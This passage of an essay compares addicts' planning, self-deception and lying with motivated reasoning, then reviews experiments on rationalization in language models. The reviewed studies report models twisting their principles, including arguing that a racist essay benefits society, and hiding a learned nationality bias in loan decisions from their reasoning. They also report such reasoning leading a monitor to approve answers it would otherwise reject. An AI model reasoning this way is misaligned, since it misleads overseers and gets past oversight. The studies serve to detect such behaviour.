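Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner begin their comparison with a young man they call Dave. As a doctor on a psychiatric ward, Mir-Montazeri has treated people like him. They combined several stories and changed details to protect patients. Dave started taking drugs at 14, mostly heroin, and became homeless after fights with his family about the drugs. He repeatedly came home crying and asked to sleep on the couch for a few nights. Each time, his family believed he had changed, but within days he disappeared with their money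 and valuables.

Dave would have needed to know what would persuade his parents, where they kept their money and when nobody was watching. His parents also remembered his last visit, so he couldn't rely on habit alone. None of the experiments on goals or habits required this much planning, so the story is better evidence than they are that a craving can direct a person's general abilities. But doctors remember striking cases, and we don't know whether Dave had really resolved to stop or had only told his parents that he had.

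### Decisions that seem to have nothing to do with drinking

People can also arrange a relapse without lying to anyone else. Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt (1999), in *Relapse Prevention*, describe what Marlatt called "apparently irrelevant decisions", small choices that each seem harmless but together lead someone into a situation where they are very likely to drink. For example, a man who has given up alcohol buys a bottle of liquor in case guests visit. Some weeks later he is alone with it after a bad day and asks how anyone could expect him not to drink with a bottle in the house. In Marlatt's account, such decisions may let people enjoy the drink while denying responsibility for it.

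This is close to what the drinker did on Mill Street, because the guests provide both an excuse and a way to get the alcohol. It also differs from traditional models of relapse. According to *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors*, those models often attributed relapse to cravings or withdrawal, which they treated as symptoms of a disease, while Marlatt's approach puts more weight on a person's circumstances and thoughts.

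People usually identify these decisions after they have relapsed, which makes a hidden motive hard to establish. Nobody can drink without first getting near alcohol, so anyone looking back will find a decision that led there. Suppose a man tosses a coin to choose between two equally short ways home, one of which passes his old bar, the only place he ever relapses. He will have taken that street on every evening he relapsed, although his choice had no hidden motive. To detect a motive, a researcher would need a diary of all a man's evenings, including sober ones. If someone took the street with the bar on 50% of ordinary evenings but 80% of evenings when he had reported a craving beforehand, the craving probably influenced his route.

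Many relapses don't seem to involve such preparation. In Marlatt's analysis of people treated as inpatients for alcoholism, bad moods and conflicts with other people triggered more than half of the relapses, and social pressure triggered more than a fifth. Larimer and colleagues add that people often have their first drink in a situation they didn't expect.

Therapists now teach clients to treat apparently irrelevant decisions as warning signs of relapse. *Behavioral Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* cites a review of 24 randomised trials in which relapse-prevention treatment was associated with less severe relapses. But the treatment also teaches people to avoid places that trigger cravings and to cope with bad moods, so its success doesn't show that the decisions had a hidden motive.

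*The Pornography “Rebooting” Experience*, a study of journals that people kept on an online forum while trying to give up pornography, shows what the excuses can feel like. One 42-year-old man spent an afternoon arguing with his own brain about whether this could be the last time, or whether a small peek would be so bad, and did very little work. His craving produced excuses and took up his attention, as elaborated intrusion theory would predict. But unlike the people Kunda describes, he recognised the excuses as excuses. He also didn't need a clever plan, because pornography is easy to find online.

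### Wanting without liking

People often keep seeking a drug as the pleasure fades, so enjoyment alone doesn't explain why they take it. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation in 1993, which they review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They argue that brain systems using the chemical messenger dopamine produce the pull of a reward, which they call "wanting", but not the pleasure of having it. In some people, drugs make these systems more sensitive for a long time, so these people "want" the drug more and more without liking it any more than before.

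"Wanting" is in quotation marks because it differs from ordinary wanting. A person who wants something in the ordinary sense can state the goal, such as getting home by six. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, "wanting" depends less on thought-out goals and more on cues that a person has learned to associate with the reward, such as the sight of a syringe. The strength of the urge also depends on the current state of the dopamine systems. "Wanting" can be unconscious and need not be pleasant, according to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*.

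This helps the comparison with AI, because it suggests that a drive can influence behaviour without any expectation of pleasure. A language model might therefore have a tendency with similar effects even if it feels nothing. But the theory doesn't explain how the drive gains control of planning. A sensitised dopamine system could explain why Dave feels a strong urge when he sees his dealer, but not how he works out what to tell his mother. Byrnes tries to explain this with the idea that the appeal of a reward spreads back to the steps that lead to it.

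*Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* accepts that drugs can strengthen motivation but raises a different objection, that the theory neglects what normally restrains it. It proposes that some people's response to frustration no longer holds them back. Two people might steal equally often, one because his craving is unusually strong and the other because very little restrains an ordinary craving, and we couldn't tell which was which from the thefts alone.

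### Are addicts single-minded?

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think that as addiction progresses, people become more like a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. People with an addiction lose interest in food, sex and old friends, and use up their money and relationships to get the drug.

The comparison relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. His five examples are acquiring resources, improving technology, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and staying alive. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find the first three in addicts. They say addicts don't try to become more intelligent, presumably because other intermediate goals are easier to achieve.

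They admit that their case for the third goal is a stretch. Bostrom has in mind an agent that protects its goals from change, whereas addicts probably don't set out to protect their addiction. Addicts spend time with other users in a culture that separates itself from the rest of society, and this makes it harder to stop. But someone might prefer the company of other users simply because they don't criticise him. He would then stay addicted longer even if he had no drive to preserve the addiction.

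Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also describe two limits of the comparison. People's mental abilities tend to decline as addiction progresses, which reduces the harm they can do, but AI has no such restraint by default. Addicts are also human, and we share so much with Dave that we can guess a good deal about what he wants and how he understands a request. The same guesses could badly mislead us about an AI.

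A third limit, which they don't list, is that people with addictions respond to ordinary incentives. In contingency management, a clinic rewards patients, often with vouchers, when a urine test shows that they haven't taken a drug. Randomised trials have repeatedly found that these rewards help people abstain while the programme lasts, though the benefit often shrinks afterwards. A person who cared only about cocaine would turn down a cinema ticket unless he could trade it for more cocaine than he had given up, so patients who abstain to earn one must still care about something else.

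In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman argues that addiction remains a matter of choice, because people tend to stop when work, family or money gives them a good enough reason. He cites large American surveys suggesting that most people who were ever addicted to an illegal drug have stopped, often by their thirties and without treatment. The surveys may overstate recovery, since they miss people who have died and many who are homeless or in prison. A person who stops at 32 may still have spent ten years planning skilfully to get drugs.

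Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner are much gloomier, and say that most patients relapse within ten years of successful treatment. Both accounts could be right, because doctors don't see a typical sample of the people who become addicted. Suppose 100 people in a town become addicted each year. Eighty of them recover after four years, and the other twenty stay addicted for thirty. After thirty years, the town has 80 × 4 = 320 addicted people who will recover quickly and 20 × 30 = 600 who won't. If a doctor sees a random sample of them, about 65% will have the long-lasting kind of addiction, although only 20% of people who become addicted do. If the worst cases are also the most likely to seek treatment or end up in hospital, her patients will be even less typical.

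Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's own account of treatment also suggests that addicts aren't single-minded. They call a patient's own motivation essential to recovery, and they describe motivational interviewing, in which patients choose cards naming the values that matter most to them, such as love or honesty, and explain why. Eventually the patient sees that these values conflict with taking drugs. The method could work only if the patient still held those values.

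People with addictions still have other goals, so addiction is a better model for an otherwise cooperative AI with one bad tendency than for a mind with only one goal. A woman may love her children, keep her job and be willing to give up cocaine in exchange for a month of vouchers, yet still find ingenious ways to get it on other days. She resembles such an AI more closely than a paperclip maximiser does.

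### Deception that people know about

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that addicts often deceive people because they need help from those who want them to stop. An addict may need money, shelter or a prescription from someone who won't help if they know what he intends, so he pretends to share that person's aim until he has what he needs. Examples of this deception include making empty promises, threatening self-harm and pretending to be ill to get medication.

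A man who fakes back pain to get a prescription knows that his back doesn't hurt, so he is scheming rather than engaging in motivated reasoning. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner add that addicts tend to lie only when they have something to gain. This suggests that addicts keep an accurate record of the facts, as Pinker's account of deception requires, since they could hardly pick those moments without one.

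Other cases are harder to judge. When Dave cries at his parents' door, he may be lying. He may have talked himself into believing that he has changed, despite the evidence. Or he may sincerely intend to stop and then give in when the craving returns on Thursday, in which case he need not have deceived anyone, including himself. His parents lose their money in all three cases. But if he checked on the first evening where they kept their cash, he is less likely to have changed his mind on Thursday.

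Mir-Montazeri learned to pay less attention to what her patients said and more to what they did. This is sensible for a doctor because it protects her whether patients are lying or have convinced themselves, but it doesn't tell her which is happening. Addicts' frequent lies are the wrong kind of evidence for motivated reasoning in AI, because people who lie don't believe what they are saying.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

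Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether competitive debaters come to believe the position they are assigned to defend, even though nobody expects them to believe it. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. In each round, the organisers assigned sides at random, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Debaters answered questions before they knew the topic, just before speaking, and after the hour-long debate.

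One motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that a related factual statement was true, such as one about how many British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also estimated the probability that their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Their own debate didn't count, so confidence in their own speaking shouldn't have affected the answer. They then divided money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the motion.

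The two groups gave the same answers to the factual questions before they knew their sides. After 15 minutes of preparation, their estimates differed by about 7 percentage points, and each side leaned towards the facts that would help it. Their ratings of how strong each side's case was also came to differ by about 6 points. Their charity choices did not clearly differ before the debate and differed only slightly afterwards.

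These effects were about a fifth as large as the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed, but they lasted. During the online debates, the average number of arguments debaters could give for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, so they had been listening. Yet the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only to about 5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Most of this gap remained when debaters answered the questions again at the end of the online tournaments.

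Debaters with more than the median years of practice were less biased in their factual beliefs, with a gap of about 4 points compared with 10 for the others, but they were just as biased about the strength of their side. The bias persists among debaters even though their colleagues know about it. Adjudicators, most of whom know competitive debating well, predicted that debaters would be biased and even overestimated how much their factual beliefs would differ.

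Debaters could win money for accurate answers, and at the online tournaments the prize was either €5 or €50. The larger prize did not clearly reduce the bias. But the payment rule gave debaters little reason to correct a small one. A debater who reported the probability *r* won the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the statement was true and 1 − *r*² if it was false. If her unbiased estimate would have been *p*, her overall chance of winning was

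*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The last term is the penalty for reporting something other than *p*. If each side shifted by half of the 7-point gap, the penalty was 0.035², or about 0.0012. That is worth 6 cents with the €50 prize and less than a cent with the €5 prize. Schwardmann and colleagues found a larger loss, about €2 with the €50 prize, when they compared debaters with adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side. But some debaters may have shifted much further than the average, and the adjudicators may already have known more. We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about whether high stakes would remove the bias.

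The organisers assigned sides at random, so debaters' earlier opinions can't explain the gap. It is harder to tell whether the wish to win caused it. Debaters listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and thinking of those arguments may have been enough to change their minds, as writing the essay seems to have been in the multi-laboratory replication. The imbalance in arguments statistically accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. The wish to win may explain some of the rest, but so may how convincing each argument seemed, which the count didn't measure.

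Organisers could use Babcock and colleagues' method and have debaters prepare both sides before learning which one they would defend. If their beliefs still shifted as soon as they knew, the wish to win would be a more likely cause.

Debaters whose beliefs already suited their assigned side received slightly higher scores, which fits von Hippel and Trivers's theory that self-deception helps people persuade others. But chance could easily explain the difference. We can also learn little about recruitment from the experiment, because although debaters used their general abilities to win, they openly accepted winning as their aim.

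### Bankers who bought houses

Salespeople face a similar pressure for much longer than 15 minutes. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research by Linnainmaa and others that found financial advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds that paid them commissions. The advisers apparently believed their own advice, but people who already liked such funds may have been more likely to become advisers. In a laboratory experiment by Chen and Gesche, people who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves than people with no commission. This suggests that the commission itself can change what people believe.

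The American housing boom is a larger case. Banks pooled mortgages and sold investors shares in the repayments. This practice, called securitization, helped raise house prices. In 20 large metropolitan areas, prices doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by 2011. Many people later suspected that the bankers had seen the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what the bankers had done with their own homes.

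They chose 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitization industry's main conference in 2006. For comparison, they chose 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. They used public records to trace the homes each person had bought and sold. Managers who expected a crash should have sold their homes, or at least avoided buying more.

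The managers did neither. In 2005, they bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant. The managers were also no more likely than the analysts to sell during the boom. From 2000 to 2010, all three groups would have done better by keeping the homes they started with, and the managers lost more by trading than the analysts did. Managers who sold mortgage investments did worse with their own homes than managers who bought them.

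One explanation is that the managers were earning more and could afford bigger houses. Cheng and colleagues found that the managers' recorded incomes had risen faster than the analysts'. But managers who knew their bonuses would soon end should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and there was little sign that they did, though the income records were patchy. Managers who lost their jobs were also especially likely to sell homes, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

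This is fairly good evidence that the average manager didn't secretly expect house prices to collapse, but it doesn't show that managers were honest about everything they sold. In emails that came out in later lawsuits, some people in the industry called mortgage investments garbage. Someone could have known that a particular set of loans was bad while sincerely believing that house prices in general would keep rising. Property records also don't show people's other investments, which some managers may have used to protect themselves.

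The managers may have been optimistic because they wanted to believe in the boom, since their pay and status depended on it. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose the job. Or the managers may have made an ordinary mistake. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't show why the managers were unaware of the bubble, and that even someone who reasoned perfectly from the same information might have missed it.

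The managers on the selling side may have done worse because they wanted to believe what they told customers, or because optimists prefer jobs on that side. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. That makes the managers' mistake look more avoidable, although property lawyers may have had other advantages when buying homes.

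Like the debaters, the managers used their skills for an aim they openly accepted, so their case says little about recruitment either.

To start separating the three explanations, a bank could assign new employees at random to the mortgage desk or another department. If those on the mortgage desk bought more houses, their earlier optimism couldn't be the reason. To separate motive from error, the bank could also pay a random half of the mortgage desk a bonus for each sale and the other half a fixed salary worth the same on average. Both halves would see the same information and hear the same talk. If the employees with bonuses bought more houses for themselves, their stake in the boom would be the most likely cause.

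## Experiments on rationalization in language models

Rationalization is easier to study experimentally in language models than in bank staff, whom banks are unlikely to assign to desks at random for an experiment. Researchers can train copies of one model to favour opposite answers and be fairly sure that training caused the difference between them. They can also read what each copy writes before it answers, and measure the activity inside the network while it writes.

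Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train a tendency into Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model with about eight billion weights. They then gave the model written principles that required the opposite behaviour and examined how it reasoned about the conflict.

### Principles that conflict with training

The experiments used five settings. In one, the model received harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank at gunpoint, and training rewarded it for complying. In two others, it gave advice on choosing between a safe option with a guaranteed middling result and a risky one that could turn out better or worse. Training rewarded one copy of the model for recommending the safe option and another for recommending the risky one. The last two settings had the same design, but with a choice between a payoff now and a larger one later.

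Training lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, giving its reasoning before its answer. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama scored each response from 1 to 10 for how fully it complied. In the other settings, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 if it didn't. The training procedure then used the best and worst responses to each prompt to adjust the weights, making responses like the best one more likely. Howe and Carroll didn't reward any particular style of reasoning.

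They tested the models on about 60 new prompts in each setting, this time adding the principles. A model trained to recommend the immediate payoff, for example, received principles that favoured the later one. For harmful requests, the principles were to consider the user's intent, the possible risks, and how the model's response would reduce them.

Over the ten rounds, the models followed the principles less and less in all five settings, and their reasoning became more strained. They often cited the principles but twisted them to fit the answer that training had rewarded. In one response, the model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people into fighting racism. In another, the principles required choosing the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, partly on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a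 year".

The risk settings provide the best evidence that training caused this. One copy was trained to be cautious and another to take risks, and each produced reasons for its trained preference when its principles favoured the opposite. If the cause had been caution in the original model or one badly written set of principles, only one copy should have done this. The legal bargaining experiments used similar logic, with the roles of motorcyclist and driver assigned at random.

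Reward may not be essential, though. Howe and Carroll cite work by James Chua and colleagues, who trained models to imitate harmful answers without reinforcement learning. In their reasoning, those models also came to play down dangers.

### Checking the ratings

Howe and Carroll gave a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the principles, the prompt and the reasoning, and had it rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the two researchers rated 50 responses from the eighth round of one payoff setting. The two ratings matched in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. In one case, one rating was 1 and the other was 5.

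The researchers also divided the scale into two categories, genuine and motivated, and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on a proportion *A* of cases and would agree on a proportion *C* by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

For example, two raters who each call half of the responses motivated would agree on about half of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Howe and Carroll's kappa was 0.80, which is high.

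This shows that the researcher and Gemini used the label similarly, but they could have shared a mistake. Both could see when the reasoning was heading for an answer that the principles opposed, and might have called it motivated for that reason alone. A model that had merely misunderstood the principles could have received the same rating. A stricter check would include responses from untrained models that had misread the principles, and use raters who didn't know which model wrote each response. The original check also covered only one of the five settings, and Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once.

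The main weakness of the study is the order of the steps in the prompt. In every setting except the one with harmful requests, the prompt had the model state what it thought the correct response was before working through the principles one by one. Ten rounds of training had taught it what to answer at that first step. Once it had recommended taking the money now, it had to either contradict itself or make the principles fit its answer. The prompt may therefore have produced some of the after-the-fact justification that the experiment was meant to detect.

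Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes the whole response in a single pass. The principles are in its prompt when it gives its first answer, so that answer can already reflect the need to follow them plausibly. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A committee member who must announce her vote before discussing the rules will probably defend that vote, even if she has already read the rules.

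In additional experiments, the researchers removed the opening question and told the models to follow the principles rigorously. The models then obeyed more on average, but in most settings they still became less obedient over training, and their reasoning still became more strained, though less smoothly. The harmful-request setting, which never had an opening question, showed the same trend. So the order of the prompt probably exaggerated the effect but didn't cause it.

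The stricter prompt also left less room for interpretation, so we don't know which of the two changes made the models more obedient. If it was the stricter wording, the models would resemble Gilovich's sports fans, who kept believing in a losing team only when they had a fluke to blame. An experiment could test this by changing the order and the wording separately.

Howe and Carroll also found that, as training went on, the reasoning more often led a small monitoring model to approve answers that it rejected when shown the answers alone.

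Howe and Carroll acknowledge that no AI company would deliberately train a model only on examples that conflict with its own rules. They ask whether a model would rationalize 5% of the time if 5% of its training examples conflicted with the rules, or whether it would learn to ignore those examples. The answer matters a great deal for how often models rationalize in practice.

### Unfaithful reasoning and biased reasoning

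A chain of thought can mislead an overseer by misreporting the reasoning behind a decision or by accurately reporting biased reasoning. For example, two imaginary loan officers, Helen and Martin, both reject foreign applicants whom they would have accepted if they were citizens. Helen decides as soon as she sees an applicant's nationality, then writes on the form about income. Martin reads everyone's finances carefully and writes down exactly what persuaded him, but a small debt alarms him when the applicant is foreign and seems trivial when the applicant isn't.

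Helen's form is unfaithful because it gives reasons that didn't produce her decision, while Martin's faithfully records biased reasoning. A manager who could check each form against the officer's thoughts would catch Helen but not Martin.

Howe and Carroll make this distinction and say they study biased reasoning. They treat bias as independent of faithfulness, since a chain of thought could be biased or unfaithful without being both. But they didn't test whether the written reasoning produced the models' answers, so their models could have resembled either officer.

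A preliminary study, *Do models say what they learn*, comes closer to testing this. The researchers invented applicants for a $5,000 loan, choosing each one's age, gender, education, job, income, expenses and nationality at random. They told Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, another small model, to assess whether each applicant was likely to repay, but during training they rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

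The model learned this rule within about 150 steps of training. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations matched the rule about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. It used the word "Canadian" or "American" in 44% of responses, barely more than before training, and usually when repeating the applicant's details.

One applicant was a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When the prompt described him as Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income. When the researchers changed only his nationality, to American, the model said the shortfall suggested financial strain and called the loan a significant portion of his income.

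In another version, training rewarded the model for approving people who spent more than they earned and rejecting the rest. The model had always written a lot about income and expenses, and it still did. It turned down an applicant with a surplus of $90, saying he had little room for more debt, but described another applicant's deficit of $940 as not significant. Either response might seem reasonable on its own, and the bias becomes obvious only when they are compared, so an overseer who reads each chain of thought separately could easily miss it.

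To test whether the reasoning affected the recommendation, the researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the written reasoning fixed, and had the model make its recommendation again. A model like Helen should change its recommendation to match the new nationality, while one like Martin should keep it, because the reasoning hadn't changed. The recommendation stayed the same about 85% of the time.

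This suggests that the model was more like Martin, but readers of the study raised two objections. One reader pointed out that the reasoning often nearly states the verdict at the end, for example by saying that the applicant is likely to repay, so the model could simply have copied it. Another suggested that the network may compute a verdict before it writes anything and then use its own text as a reminder. On this view, the text affects the recommendation only because training never pushed the model to ignore it, and longer or more varied training might remove the effect.

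When one of the researchers let the model keep reasoning after the switch, the share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. In one case, the model added a sentence that led it to the opposite recommendation. When the researcher deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new ending, about 37% of its recommendations stayed the same.

This could mean that the model steers its argument towards the verdict that training rewarded, but a simpler routine would have the same effect. The model might have learned to write worried phrases about Americans and relaxed phrases about Canadians, and then to recommend whatever the phrases suggest. If it could write more, it would add more phrases of the kind it had learned to use. This routine is like that of the robot that grabs any trash near the centre of its view, and we would hardly call it a motive.

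The researchers could test this by leaving out the applicants' income, expenses and age, which the model usually uses for its excuses, and stating instead what each applicant wanted the money for. If the model said that an American's kitchen repairs could wait but a Canadian's were urgent, it would be finding new reasons for the same verdict. If it stopped discriminating, it had probably learned only which financial phrases to use.

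The model may also have left out nationality for a reason other than concealment. Its developers had already trained it as a well-behaved assistant, which may have discouraged it from citing nationality in a loan decision, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a reason that a model never gives. The researchers found some support for this with other traits, such as age and education. The model usually cited a trait somewhat more often after training if citing it had tended to accompany correct answers beforehand, and less often if citing it had tended to accompany wrong ones.

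### Looking for the answer inside the model

If a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning, researchers might be able to find signs of this in its activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. To look for them, researchers can use a probe, a separate program that learns to predict something about the model from its activations. They train the probe on cases where they already know the correct prediction, then test it on new ones. If the probe does well, the activations contain the relevant information, though this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

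In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense, with and without a hint. Some hints said that an expert had chosen a particular answer. Others put that answer in an earlier reply that appeared to come from the model, or in a formatting tag that labelled it as correct.

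When a hint favours A, Mirtaheri and Belkin call a model's response motivated if the model chooses B without the hint and A with it, aligned if it chooses A both times, and resistant if it chooses B both times. They tested the probes only on responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint, so the motivated ones argue for A as if the hint had played no part, although the model chose B without it.

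The probe classifies a new case by comparing it with cases it has already seen. If *x* stands for the activations in the new case and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for those in the known cases, its score is

*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ · exp(−*d*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) / *L*).

Here *d* is the distance between two sets of activations, and *L* sets how quickly a known case loses influence as that distance grows. The probe learns the weights *a*ᵢ from the correct labels. It also finds which differences in the activations affect its score most, counts them more heavily in the distance, and repeats the process.

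Mirtaheri and Belkin report how often a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated response higher than a randomly chosen response of another kind. This would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened between 65% and 82% of the time when the probes were applied before the models had written any reasoning.

The researchers then looked only at responses that ended with the hinted answer and tested whether the probes could tell if the hint had changed the model's answer. For comparison, they gave GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the question with its hint, the full reasoning and the answer. The early probes, which used only activations from before the reasoning began, did about as well as GPT-5 nano. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better, though by a smaller margin for Llama.

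They also trained probes to identify which answer the hint had favoured. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, probes on the best layer were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning. Midway through, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could also identify the hint at the end when the model had rejected it, so detecting it there doesn't show that it determined the answer.

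An early prediction could also succeed even if the model had not yet settled on an answer. A teacher may predict which students will copy from their neighbours because she knows who hasn't studied, even though none of them has decided to copy yet. Similarly, the activations might reveal that a model is unsure of the answer and so easy to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin say it is not yet known which features the probes rely on and whether those features help cause the motivated reasoning.

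The results bear on Pinker's requirement that a self-deceiver have an accurate representation somewhere. At the end of the reasoning, the activations contain information about whether the hint changed the answer, even though the text omits it. To show that the model fully meets his requirement, a researcher would also have to show that the network represents the hint's influence as an influence, and that this representation controls what the model writes.

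### When changing the answer is reasonable

A model that changes its answer after a hint might simply be trying to get the answer right. Imagine that it gives B a 50% chance of being correct, A 30%, and C and D 10% each. It then learns that an expert chose A. If such experts are right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to choose any of the three wrong answers, the expert would choose A with probability 0.8 if A is correct and about 0.067 if it isn't. The probability that A is correct is now

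0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.067) ≈ 0.84.

The model should switch to A. On an algebra problem it has worked out, it might instead give B a 97% chance and the other answers 1% each. The same advice would then raise A only to about 11%, so the model should stay with B.

This fits Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that the models resisted hints most on algebra problems and were much easier to sway on common-sense questions. So a switch to the hinted answer doesn't show that anything in the model favoured that answer for its own sake, though Mirtaheri and Belkin call it motivated. The fault is that the model then argues for A without mentioning the expert, which is rationalization even though an accuracy goal could have produced the answer.

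The hint had the strongest effect when it was presented as the model's own earlier reply. The prompt then asked the model to explain its reasoning for an answer it had apparently already given, which is close to asking it to defend that answer. Telling the model that the hinted answer came from rolling a die would be a good way to rule out reasonable deference. If the model still switched to that answer and argued for it, trying to be accurate would no longer be a good explanation for the switch, although the model might just be repeating a letter it had recently read.

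Larger models also leave out hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite earlier work in which DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models in early 2025, often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced their answers.

### Models with a political identity

Experimenters can also give a model a reason to favour one side by assigning it a persona. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models personas based on political and social characteristics. The models then did two tasks taken from research on people, telling true headlines from false ones and judging numerical evidence.

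Models with personas were up to 9% worse than models without them at telling true headlines from false ones. In the second task, which resembled Kahan's gun control experiment, models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to judge the evidence correctly when the right answer suited that persona's politics. An increase from 40% correct to 76% would be that large. These are the largest differences Dash and colleagues found, so the typical ones were smaller. Prompts designed to reduce the bias mostly didn't work.

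The model may give a wrong answer because it accurately predicts what the character would say, much as a novelist can write a character who misreads a table about gun control without misreading it herself. Telling the model to take on a political identity also tells it to answer as such a person would, and the training text contains many descriptions of partisans getting the facts wrong. This would also explain why the prompts had little effect, since a request for accuracy conflicts with the request to stay in character.

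The experiment still identifies a practical problem, because a bias that comes with a role affects users just as much as any other. Researchers could test whether the persona affects the reasoning itself by having the model do the arithmetic before revealing that the table is about gun control. If the model calculated correctly and still gave the conclusion its persona would prefer, the persona would have affected the answer but not the calculation.

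### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Other researchers have looked for something like a motive in models that haven't been given a political identity. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the classic experiment in which people write an essay against their own view. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a favourable or unfavourable essay about Vladimir Putin or, in control conversations, an essay about the normal distribution in statistics. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated, asked it not to rely on the essay, and had it rate Putin on four questions about his leadership and its results for Russia.

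In the first study, with 150 conversations, GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after a favourable essay than after the neutral one, and much lower after an unfavourable one. Each difference was roughly two standard deviations, far more than experiments on people usually find. Lehr and colleagues recognised a simple possible explanation, that praise earlier in a conversation might make later praise more likely.

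In a second study, with 900 conversations, Lehr and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the earlier text alone caused the shift. In half of the conversations, they instructed GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but added that one kind of essay would be more useful. They argued that if the earlier text alone were the cause, this apparent choice should make no difference.

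The essays shifted the rating more when the prompt offered a choice. Compared with the neutral essay, a favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations when the prompt required it and by 1.24 when the prompt offered a choice. An unfavourable essay lowered it by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. Lehr and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality and tone, and found that differences between the essays didn't explain the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, but leave open how closely its behaviour reflects what happens in people.

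However, about three-quarters of the shift occurred without a choice, whereas the classic theory predicts little shift in people who had to write the essay. In the large replication with human participants, freedom to refuse made no significant difference, so GPT-4o matched the textbook account better than those people did. It may have learned the pattern from the many descriptions of such experiments in its training text.

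Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, challenged the conclusion more directly. They repeated the first study in three ways, each time comparing essays the model wrote with essays the user supplied. The model's ratings shifted towards the essay's position regardless of who had written it. A wish to be consistent with one's own actions can't explain the shift when the user supplied the essay, because the model had no action of its own to justify.

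But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, which was the main evidence for a self. They argue instead that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can greatly alter what a model writes. This could reasonably explain the result, because the two prompts differed in wording as well as in whether they offered a choice. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, say that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate the criticism. An experiment with dozens of differently worded prompts, half of them offering a choice, would help settle whether choice itself matters.

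Some related simulations suggest that language models don't show this kind of attitude change in every situation. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people, based on language models, that went through three classic experiments, including one in which people do a boring task and then tell someone that it was interesting. The researchers gave some of the simulated people explicit reasoning procedures based on three psychological theories of why attitudes change. A simpler version, the "Minimal actor", didn't change its attitudes in any condition.

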